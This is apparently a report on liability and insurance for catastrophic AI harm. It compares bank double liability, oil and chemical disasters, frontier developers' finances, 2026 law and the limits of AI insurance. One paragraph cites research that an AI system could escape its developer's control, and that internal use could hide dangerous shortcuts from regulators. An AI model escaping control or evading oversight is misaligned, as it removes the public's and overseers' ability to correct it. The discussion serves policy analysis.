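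Banking law has at times come close to the remedy that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for torts. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks and many state-chartered banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares, so someone holding shares with a face value of $1,000 might owe another $1,000 to the depositors. Congress dropped the rule for national banks in the 1930s, around the time it introduced federal deposit insurance.

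States set different liability rules for the banks they chartered, so economists can compare how those banks behaved. Benjamin Esty found that banks whose shareholders faced stricter liability held fewer risky assets. Richard Grossman found that banks under double liability took less risk in ordinary times, but he found no clear difference during widespread financial distress. But Felipe Aldunate and colleagues found that during the Great Depression, state banks with stricter liability failed less often than similar banks in neighboring states. Stricter liability therefore seems to have made banks more cautious, though the findings conflict on whether this effect lasts in a severe crisis. States that imposed stricter liability may also have supervised their banks more closely, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

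*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers in nineteenth-century New England who worked under the same rules but had different amounts of family wealth at risk if their banks failed. A wife's property traditionally passed into her husband's control, where his creditors could reach it. New laws then protected the property of women who married after a certain date, so only bankers who had married earlier could lose their wives' fortunes along with their own.

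The researchers followed banks from 1867 to 1880. Those run by men who had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the banker's liability had fallen most, chiefly among men with wealthy wives. This is good evidence that liability was the cause, because a general difference between older and younger husbands would not obviously depend on the wife's wealth. It does not rule out the possibility that reckless men were quicker to seek rich wives once the law protected the money.

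More caution can do harm if bankers stop lending to worthwhile businesses. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign of this at the county level, where weaker liability did not increase investment by firms. They also examined about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census to see which had installed steam power, an expensive new technology at the time. According to the Cato Institute's *For Richer, for Poorer*, firms in counties with more banking capital were more likely to have steam engines, but whether the bankers had married before or after the law made no difference. These findings weaken the usual defense of limited liability, at least for bank managers. Steam was a proven technology by 1870, though, and cautious bankers might have been less willing to finance an unproven one.

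### Companies that could pay

Several of the worst industrial accidents in American history happened to companies that could pay billions of dollars, so having little to lose is not the only reason companies are careless.

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the cleanup and another $900 million to settle civil claims by the federal and state governments. A jury found that the company had been reckless and awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court cut to about $500 million in 2008. Exxon could pay all of this without becoming insolvent, but its wealth had not prevented the spill.

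BP's *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010 killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic losses and damage to natural resources at $75 million, with exceptions for gross negligence and breaches of safety rules. BP waived the cap, and its total bill eventually came to about $65 billion, including cleanup costs and fines that the cap never covered. A small company in BP's place might have paid the $75 million, or gone bankrupt, and left almost everything else to the victims and the government.

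BP also had recent experience of the consequences of accidents, as an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. It still took risks on the *Deepwater Horizon* well that a federal judge later called grossly negligent.

PG&E, a California electricity and gas company, shows that even a very large company can run out of money. In November 2018, one of its aging power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Two months later PG&E filed for bankruptcy, expecting wildfire claims of perhaps $30 billion. California courts can hold utilities strictly liable for fires their equipment starts, so PG&E had a strong legal reason to maintain the line. One of its gas pipelines had already exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. The bankruptcy plan gave wildfire victims a trust nominally worth $13.5 billion, half of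 it in PG&E shares.

These cases show that the ability to pay is not enough to make a company careful. They do not prove that large companies are careless. An accident can happen even when a company takes efficient care, because no affordable amount of care removes every risk, and a list of disasters leaves out the companies that avoided one. In Texas, the larger producers had better records than the small ones.

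DuPont's pollution with C8, a chemical it used to make Teflon, offers one explanation. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales studied internal documents that came out in court. They conclude that polluting was the profitable choice at the time, given reasonable odds of being caught, even if preventing it would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Although the pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars, they rule out ignorance, bad luck and poor governance as causes.

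Suppose, for example, that a filter costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. Society would be better off if the company bought it. But if the company sees only a 15% chance of having to pay for the harm, it expects the filter to save it only $15 million in damages, so it doesn't buy it. The company could easily pay the full $100 million, and raising its assets would not change the decision. Only a higher chance of detection, or damages larger than the harm, would change it. Shapira and Zingales add that regulation and concern for reputation also failed to stop DuPont, partly because the company controlled much of the information.

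### Applying the evidence to AI

AI companies are likely to respond to liability in some of the same ways. Drillers, chemical companies and bankers all changed their behavior when the law changed how much they could lose, but some of them moved the danger instead of reducing it. A frontier developer under stricter liability could likewise leave the riskiest uses of its models to small companies with little to lose. The Texas law suggests that lawmakers can limit this by requiring every company, even the smallest, to show in advance that someone will pay for the harm it causes.

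It is less clear how the results for small companies apply to frontier developers. The theory depends on the size of the harm relative to the company's assets. By that measure, a developer worth $200 billion may be worse placed than a small driller, even though it is similar in dollar value to BP. A producer with $86,000 of revenue could not easily pay for $120,000 of damage, but the gap was modest. A $10 trillion disaster would do damage equal to 50 times the developer's value. The smallest Texas bond covers about a fifth of the estimated damage from one orphan well, and a bond covering the same share of a $10 trillion disaster would have to be for $2 trillion.

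Even after posting a bond of that size, a developer would still need research to make the most capable AI systems reliably safe, whereas Texas drillers already knew how to plug a well and only had to pay for it. Trout points out that a developer pays for such research up front while much of the benefit goes to its rivals, so a company could underspend on it even with enough assets to cover any accident.

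The studies also depended on harms that happen often and are recorded. Texas operators abandoned about 16 wells a month before the bond requirement and about three a month afterward, so the improvement was visible within a few years. If five AI companies each ran a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year, they would cause one catastrophe every 40 years on average, and nobody could tell within a lifetime whether a new law had halved the risk. Researchers could measure smaller incidents instead, but they would have to assume that whatever reduces those also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. That assumption may be wrong, because a company can prevent small accidents and still, like the shipowner without lifeboats, neglect measures that would limit a large one.

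Oil and chemical regulators can at least inspect a leaking well or compare a plant's reports with what is in the ground. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that some of the worst dangers from AI could arise before a company releases anything, for example if a system escapes its developer's control or someone steals it. They add that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. DuPont's managers faced low odds of detection even for a chemical that stayed in the water and in people's blood for decades. A developer that takes a dangerous shortcut in an internal test, and by luck causes no harm, may leave nothing for an outsider to find.

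## What frontier developers stand to lose

Most of the worked examples so far assume a developer worth $200 billion. By late 2026 investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each, so the owners of the largest developers have far more to lose than those examples suggest. But a disaster could destroy much of that value before any victim collected it, and courts might never order the company to pay.

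### Could they survive a $20 billion bill?

In December 2025, Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages without going bankrupt. Trout chose that sum because it is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several policies might reach $20 billion in coverage.

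Using finances from mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Small startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic was a possible exception, because investors might give it more money. Investors might also give more to OpenAI, but it had lost about $5 billion in 2024, and its backers could instead try to withdraw their money after a disaster. Trout was more confident about xAI, partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. Musk's backing is a weak reason for confidence, because limited liability would let him refuse to pay.

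The answers look different with figures from late 2026.

| Developer | Value in mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? | Value in late 2026 | Could it pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | Possibly | $1.3 trillion | Yes |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | Unclear | $1.25 trillion | Probably |
| xAI | $80 billion | Probably | Part of SpaceX ($1.95 trillion) | Yes, if SpaceX pays |

Anthropic could now pay damages from the $131 billion it had on hand in October, which was most of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, according to Mowshowitz. In November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, the largest such sale on record. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, because the prospectus let them sell shares too. The business roughly breaks even. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million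 on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company also reported an $80 billion loss for the first half of the year, but most of it was an accounting entry for convertible notes that had risen in value.

News reports valued Anthropic differently after its first day of trading because they counted different shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026), which puts the value at $1.75 trillion, both used a closing price of about $97. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh) explains that about 13 billion shares would exist after the sale, which gives $1.3 trillion. Including options and other rights that could later become shares raises the count to about 18 billion and the value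 to $1.75 trillion. The lower figure is the better measure of what shareholders own today. The higher one is also somewhat relevant to how careful the company is likely to be, because companies usually grant such rights to their staff, who would lose them in a disaster.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it is private and does not have to publish its accounts. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Those investors bought less than 1% of the company, so the valuation is only a rough guide to what the rest would sell for. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI will spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. A $20 billion bill would equal about five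 months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. OpenAI could probably raise that much, having announced $110 billion of new investment in February, but it would have to do so just after an accident had frightened its investors.

xAI is now owned by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised about $75 billion by selling shares in June 2026 and could certainly pay $20 billion. But if xAI is a separate subsidiary, victims might have to pierce the corporate veil or show that SpaceX itself was at fault to collect from its parent. SpaceX could have $1.95 trillion at stake or only the value of xAI, depending on how the two companies are legally structured.

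The technology giants would still pass the test easily. Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, four times the $20 billion in the test, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Mistral, by contrast, had about $30 million of annual revenue and was valued at $6 billion in mid-2025. Even if it could sell everything it owned for that amount, it would cover less than a third of the $20 billion. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them. A developer that does this cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, so a company with little to lose may also have little control over its models after release.

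Trout concluded that a lack of assets was not the main reason to expect the large developers to be careless. Trout doubted that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That seems right for sums of this size, but $20 billion reflects what insurers can pay, and the disasters that worry people most could be hundreds of times larger. Even Apple, worth $5.1 trillion, could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

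### What owners would lose and what victims could collect

Owners stand to lose the full value of their shares, which deters them from taking risks, but the company could have much less than that left to compensate victims after a disaster.

The rise in share values should make the largest developers safer. In the earlier model of a $10 trillion disaster, raising the company's value from $200 billion to $1.3 trillion would increase its spending on care to $3.3 billion and cut the risk from 0.5% to about 0.08%. That risk is still nearly eight times the efficient level, but the large reduction is a reason to prefer that rich companies do the most dangerous work.

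However, most of a developer's share value comes from profits that investors hope it will make, and caution can endanger those too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. Suppose that skipping a dangerous step would raise the chance of losing the whole $1.3 trillion to competitors by five percentage points, while taking it carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the same amount. Skipping the step would cost the owners $65 billion on average, compared with $6.5 billion for taking it. A higher share value would increase both losses in proportion, so it wouldn't change the decision.

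Victims would have trouble collecting the $1.3 trillion because little of it is property that a bankruptcy trustee could sell. Trout points out that the assets of AI startups are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which tend to lose value when a company fails. A model that had just caused a disaster might have no buyer. The staff could also leave, since California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. After a bankruptcy they would have less reason to stay, because their shares would be worthless.

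Other creditors would also want their money. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that the company could not cancel 70% of them. OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to spend $856 billion on computing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

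A bankrupt developer could reject its contracts to rent computers, but its suppliers could then claim damages, usually with the same priority as accident victims. They could not claim the full price if they were able to rent the computers to someone else, but there might be little demand for them after an AI disaster.

Suppose a developer like Anthropic has shares worth $1.3 trillion, and $200 billion of that value comes from its cash. If the business collapses, only the cash remains, and suppliers have valid claims to $100 billion of it. The table shows what would happen if courts held the developer liable for all the harm.

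| Harm | Owners lose | Victims collect if the business keeps its value | Victims collect if the business collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | At least $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $500 billion | At least $500 billion | $500 billion | $167 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $198 billion |

If the business kept its value, the developer could pay for $500 billion of harm by selling new shares. After $10 trillion of harm, the victims could take over the whole company and would recover 13 cents per dollar lost. If the business collapsed, they would recover 2 cents.

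Suppliers' claims matter most in the middle case, a $500 billion disaster. If suppliers were owed $100 billion, they would take a sixth of the cash. If they were owed $400 billion, the victims would be left with $111 billion. After a $10 trillion disaster, suppliers owed $100 billion would get only about 1% of the cash, because the victims' claims would be so much larger.

If a disaster caused $500 billion of harm and destroyed the business, its owners would lose $1.3 trillion and most of the harm would still go uncompensated. So a company may have a strong reason to avoid harming people even if it would fail to compensate them. A government fund could compensate the victims, but it would make developers more careful only if they had to pay into it according to their risk.

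The owners' stake can also shrink without any disaster. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, which cut the higher measure of its value by about $250 billion. If the AI boom ended, the company could owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it no longer needed. Its shareholders would then have little left to lose, like the owners in Jensen and Meckling's theory who gamble with their lenders' money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company guards against this by planning around a pessimistic revenue forecast, near the 10th percentile. Even if the forecasts are accurate, revenue has roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling below that level.

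### Why a company that can pay may not have to

The largest developers could in principle pay for harms below about $1 trillion, so limited liability is not the main obstacle to making them pay. Victims would still have to win in court, and negligence is hard to prove when the industry has few settled safety standards and the developer holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model.

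Victims must also show that the developer's conduct caused their injury. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a virus, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded anyway with textbooks and a search engine. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when AI agents interact, because it is so hard to prove who caused them. If trading agents built on five companies' models together set off a financial crash, each company could blame the other four.

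A terrorist's involvement could also make it harder to hold a developer liable, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm, especially if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Frontier developers would struggle to claim that they had not foreseen misuse. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its best models could help people seeking dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer could still defend itself by pointing to its safeguards, and a developer of open-weight models could add that the criminal had removed them.

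Even a victim who wins in court may not be compensated for the full loss. Many American states limit claims for purely economic losses. They also base damages for a death largely on what the surviving relatives have lost, so a defendant can pay relatively little for killing someone without a family. Courts also do not award damages to the public for a weakened democracy.

Together, these difficulties reduce the liability a developer can expect. Suppose victims have a 50% chance of proving negligence, a 50% chance of then proving causation, and a right to compensation for 60% of the harm. The developer worth $1.3 trillion would expect to pay for only 15% of a $500 billion disaster, or $75 billion. A $10 trillion disaster would wipe out its entire value if the victims won, so it would expect to lose a quarter of that value, or $325 billion. In the earlier model, it would then accept a risk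 of about 0.3% instead of 0.08%.

This calculation leaves out losses that do not depend on a court. Customers might leave, and a government would be unlikely to let a developer carry on as before after a $10 trillion disaster. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists tighter regulation alongside legal liability as a danger to shareholders. The weakness of the courts therefore probably matters most for serious harms that are too thinly spread or too hard to trace to become a scandal.

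### The law in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm caused by AI, so victims rely mainly on state tort law. Whether they can use the stricter rules for defective products depends partly on whether courts treat an AI model as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties settled before a final ruling.

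California has gone further than most states. Since January 2026, its law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Another law, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under that law, and they are at most $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value.

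The European Union has made it easier to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI. Member states must adopt it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

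The directive still leaves large gaps. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses cannot claim for lost revenue. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies can also generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which might protect a developer whose model failed in a way nobody understood. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring negligence claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

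Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let victims sue developers under federal product-liability rules. The RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers disclosed enough about how the tools worked. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

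Some proposals could both widen and narrow liability. A draft bill that senators negotiated in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims would gain only if they could sue over a breach of the new duty and kept their existing rights under state law. A bipartisan House draft from June would, for three years, stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law might survive such a ban because it applies to everyone, but a state law making AI developers strictly liable probably would not.

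None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing bills that cover company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

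In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that California nonprofits had sued five groups of developers to stop them from building or releasing more capable systems. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to restrain an entire industry over a harm that has not happened, which is much harder than winning damages for an injury. But such an order would not depend on how much money the developers had.

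## What makes a risk uninsurable, and what insurance does to care

A company that could not pay for a disaster can try to buy insurance. The insurer collects a premium in advance and pays claims up to a limit set in the contract. If the premium rises with the danger, the company also has a reason to be careful, because it pays for the risk every year whether or not the disaster happens. But private insurers cover only certain kinds of risk.

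### Four conditions for private insurance

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures other insurers), published the standard test of whether a risk is insurable in 1982. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine criteria. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. Four conditions matter most for large accidents: insurers must be able to estimate the losses, and the losses must be largely independent of each other, have an upper bound, and not be too much under the customer's control.

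To estimate a loss, an insurer needs to know roughly how often it happens and how much it costs. Insurers have decades of claims for warehouse fires but very few claims for AI. The known AI losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Missing data may not be a lasting obstacle, because every new risk starts without any. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers can test an AI system by attacking it, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. Even so, insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious nuclear incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout worries more about the speed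 of change, since an estimate for this year's model may not apply to the next one.

A customer who can cause or conceal a loss may take advantage of the insurer, so policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. A developer also knows much more than its insurer about how it tests and uses its models. The most dangerous developers may therefore be the keenest to buy cover at a price set for the average developer, a problem economists call adverse selection.

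### Why shared failures defeat pooling

Insurers pool risk by collecting premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer a loss. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million, and their losses are independent, about 100 firms will make a claim each year, at a total cost of about $1 billion. The total usually stays within about $100 million of that average, and an insurer with $1.3 billion could pay every claim in more than 99% of years.

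If all 10,000 firms instead depend on a single AI model that has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average loss is still $1 billion a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a year when the model fails, so it needs $100 billion available at all times to be sure of paying its claims.

Investors expect a return for putting up that money. If they want 10% a year on top of the expected claims, each firm with independent losses would pay about $103,000 for $10 million of cover. Each firm that relied on the shared model would pay $1 million, or ten times its expected loss, and many of these firms would prefer to go uninsured.

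Adding customers does not solve the problem. Let σ be the standard deviation of one firm's loss (a measure of how much it varies), n the number of firms, and ρ the correlation between any two firms' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss per firm is then:

σ · √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρ)

When losses are independent, ρ is zero and the expression shrinks toward zero as the insurer adds firms. With any positive correlation, it never falls below σ · √ρ. In the example, σ is about $1 million, so even with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation per firm is at least about $100,000 however many firms join, which is as large as the average loss.

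### From a wrong answer to extinction

The four conditions give very different verdicts on different AI disasters.

| Event | Can insurers estimate it? | Are losses independent? | Is the loss bounded? | Is it outside the customer's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chatbot answer | Increasingly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Failure of one model used by thousands of firms | Roughly | No | No practical bound | Yes, for firms using the model |
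| AI-assisted pandemic | Barely | No | No practical bound | Only partly, for the developer |
| Human extinction | Barely | No | No | Only partly, for the developer |

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually harms one customer of one firm. Leung and colleagues judge that such errors meet all six of their criteria, and several insurers already cover them.

The failure of a model that many firms share is much harder to insure, even if each firm's loss is modest. Leung and colleagues conclude that this risk fails the tests of independence, bounded loss and affordable premiums. The 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike showed how a fault in ordinary software can spread across many firms, and Trout puts its cost at tens of billions of dollars. The risk of a shared model failing does meet one condition for insurability, because the firms using the model have little control over whether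 it fails.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be even harder to insure. Its likelihood depends on criminals' intentions and on safeguards that developers keep changing, and a single outbreak could cause losses in every country at once. An insurer can always limit its own loss by capping the payout, but $1 billion of cover against a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm would leave 99.99% of the harm uninsured. The risk as a whole would still be uninsurable, in the sense that private insurers would not cover it in full at any price the developer would pay.

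Extinction insurance would be worthless to the buyer and cost the seller almost nothing to provide, because nobody would survive to make or pay a claim. Competition would therefore push the premium toward zero even if the danger were high, so the premium could never reflect the danger. Trout calls existential risk obviously uninsurable on commercial terms, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce existential risk too where the two have common causes.

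### How much insurers could pay

The roughly $20 billion of cover that one company might buy is 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The whole industry could pay more, but not nearly enough. US property and casualty insurers, who cover damage and legal liability, had a surplus (what they own beyond what they expect to owe) of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to figures Trout takes from the American insurance commissioners' association. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about nine times that, and the same surplus also backs the insurance on American homes, cars and factories.

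Insurers routinely promise to pay out far more money than they have. Trout estimates that American property and casualty policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion of cover, assuming that a year's premium is typically 2% to 3% of the amount insured. Insurers can keep these promises as long as only a small fraction of customers make large claims at the same time, but if many customers use the same AI model, its failure could cause many large claims at once.

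The $20 billion ceiling exists because insurance offers investors a limited return for a risk they cannot estimate, not because the world is short of money. Investors paid about four times that amount for Anthropic's shares in its November sale. But shareholders can make enormous profits if the company succeeds, while an insurer can earn only its premium. Investors who cannot estimate the chance of disaster have little reason to risk billions for a premium.

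### What insurers cover in late 2026

People often call a risk uninsurable when it is only uninsured, excluded, unpriced or beyond insurers' capacity. A risk is uninsured if no policy covers it, perhaps because the company preferred to save the premium. It is excluded if a policy's wording rules it out, although another insurer may cover it separately. It is unpriced if a policy's wording covers it but the insurer did not consider it when setting the premium. It is beyond capacity if it could cause a loss larger than insurers can pay. AI companies and their customers face all four.

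Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the company Verisk. On January 1, 2026, Verisk's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damaged property. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

Insurers also write their own exclusions and ask state regulators to approve them. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers asked to exclude AI in 2026, and cites a finding by The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, from W. R. Berkley, would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose coverage over an unproven allegation that AI was used.

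Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to. AIG, for example, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. The 80% figure therefore measures how many insurers could withdraw cover, not how many companies have already lost it.

In May 2026 Leung and colleagues mapped 55 threats from AI against 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. In 969, the product did not apply or there was too little public evidence to judge. The remaining 461 divided as follows.

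| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear under existing wording | 127 | 28% |
| Excluded | 91 | 20% |

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a bleaker assessment in October 2025. It compared 14 categories of AI risk with eight standard types of business insurance and found at least limited cover for only 22 of the 112 combinations (20%). Leung and colleagues also counted specialist AI products, which probably explains much of the difference. They treated a risk as covered if an insurer's advertising named it, so they describe their 53% as an upper bound. Neither percentage measures how much money is available, since a $25 million policy counts as much as a $1 billion one.

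The specialist products are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered the combined losses of many firms from the failure of one model. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, in which how widely a risk was covered had little relation to how often it caused incidents. Seven products covered models gradually becoming less accurate, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered fraud using faked voices or video, the most frequent recent threat.

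Frontier developers can buy more cover, but not much compared with their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, about 0.02% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors later valued the company. According to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement. Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

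In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm on the scale that AI could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, the company doubted both insurers' expertise and their capacity. The warning alone would be weak evidence, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus. It is credible because it matches what insurers and brokers report about their own limits.

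Older policies still cover many smaller AI losses. Trout found that insurance brokers expect these policies to pay for most of the kinds of harm seen by late 2025, such as invented facts and copyright violations. They offer less protection against catastrophes, because almost all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout per claim.

Insurers may also be covering more AI risk than they realize. CSIS reports that AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose premiums did not account for it. Large unexpected losses could make insurers suddenly stop covering AI. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11 attacks, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their coverage, and the US government stepped in to support the market.

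### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools against it

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent a loss that its insurer will pay for. This reduction in care is called moral hazard.

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion faces a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident if it spends nothing on care. Every $50 million it spends removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Without insurance, it would spend about $69 million and reduce the risk to 0.5%. With full cover at a premium that ignored its precautions, it would spend nothing, so the risk would stay at 2% and the expected harm would be $200 million instead of $50 million.

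Insurers know this and have several ways to prevent it. They can leave part of the loss with the customer. If the company in the example had to pay half of any damages, it would spend about $35 million on care and reduce the risk to 1%. Insurers can also inspect the company, require safeguards, refuse to cover a reckless customer, or reject a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy.

The most precise tool against moral hazard is a premium that changes with the customer's care. If the insurer could see every precaution and reduced the premium by exactly what each one saved in expected claims, the company would again spend $69 million and reduce the risk to 0.5%. That is no more care than it took without insurance, so even perfect pricing leads to the right amount of care only if the company was already taking it.

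### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can reduce harm overall if the company was too careless to begin with. A competitive race, overconfident managers or too few assets to pay damages could each cause that carelessness. Trout says that insurance has a net regulatory effect when insurers' pricing, monitoring and research reduce harm by more than moral hazard adds.

If a $30 million safety research project would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses, no developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $100 million, so it would have a reason to fund the project and share the results. American car insurers did something similar in 1959, when they founded a research institute whose crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

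Trout also cites workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The insurers probably contributed to the decline, but new machinery and other changes in working life could have reduced injuries too.

On this account, insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because outsiders have no influence as customers and young companies tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. Trout now works for AIUC, which would benefit if more developers bought insurance, but finished the research before starting the job.

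Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz questioned this general case for insurance in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout accepts their examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard or charged too little to win customers. Some insurers helped policyholders avoid liability through token compliance or by hiding information, which made them cheaper to insure without making anyone safer. Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and mainly disagree about how often and under what conditions.

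### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent for insuring AI, because in both cases the technology changes quickly and insurers struggle to see what their customers are doing. The first hacking policies appeared in the late 1990s, and the market took about 20 years to mature.

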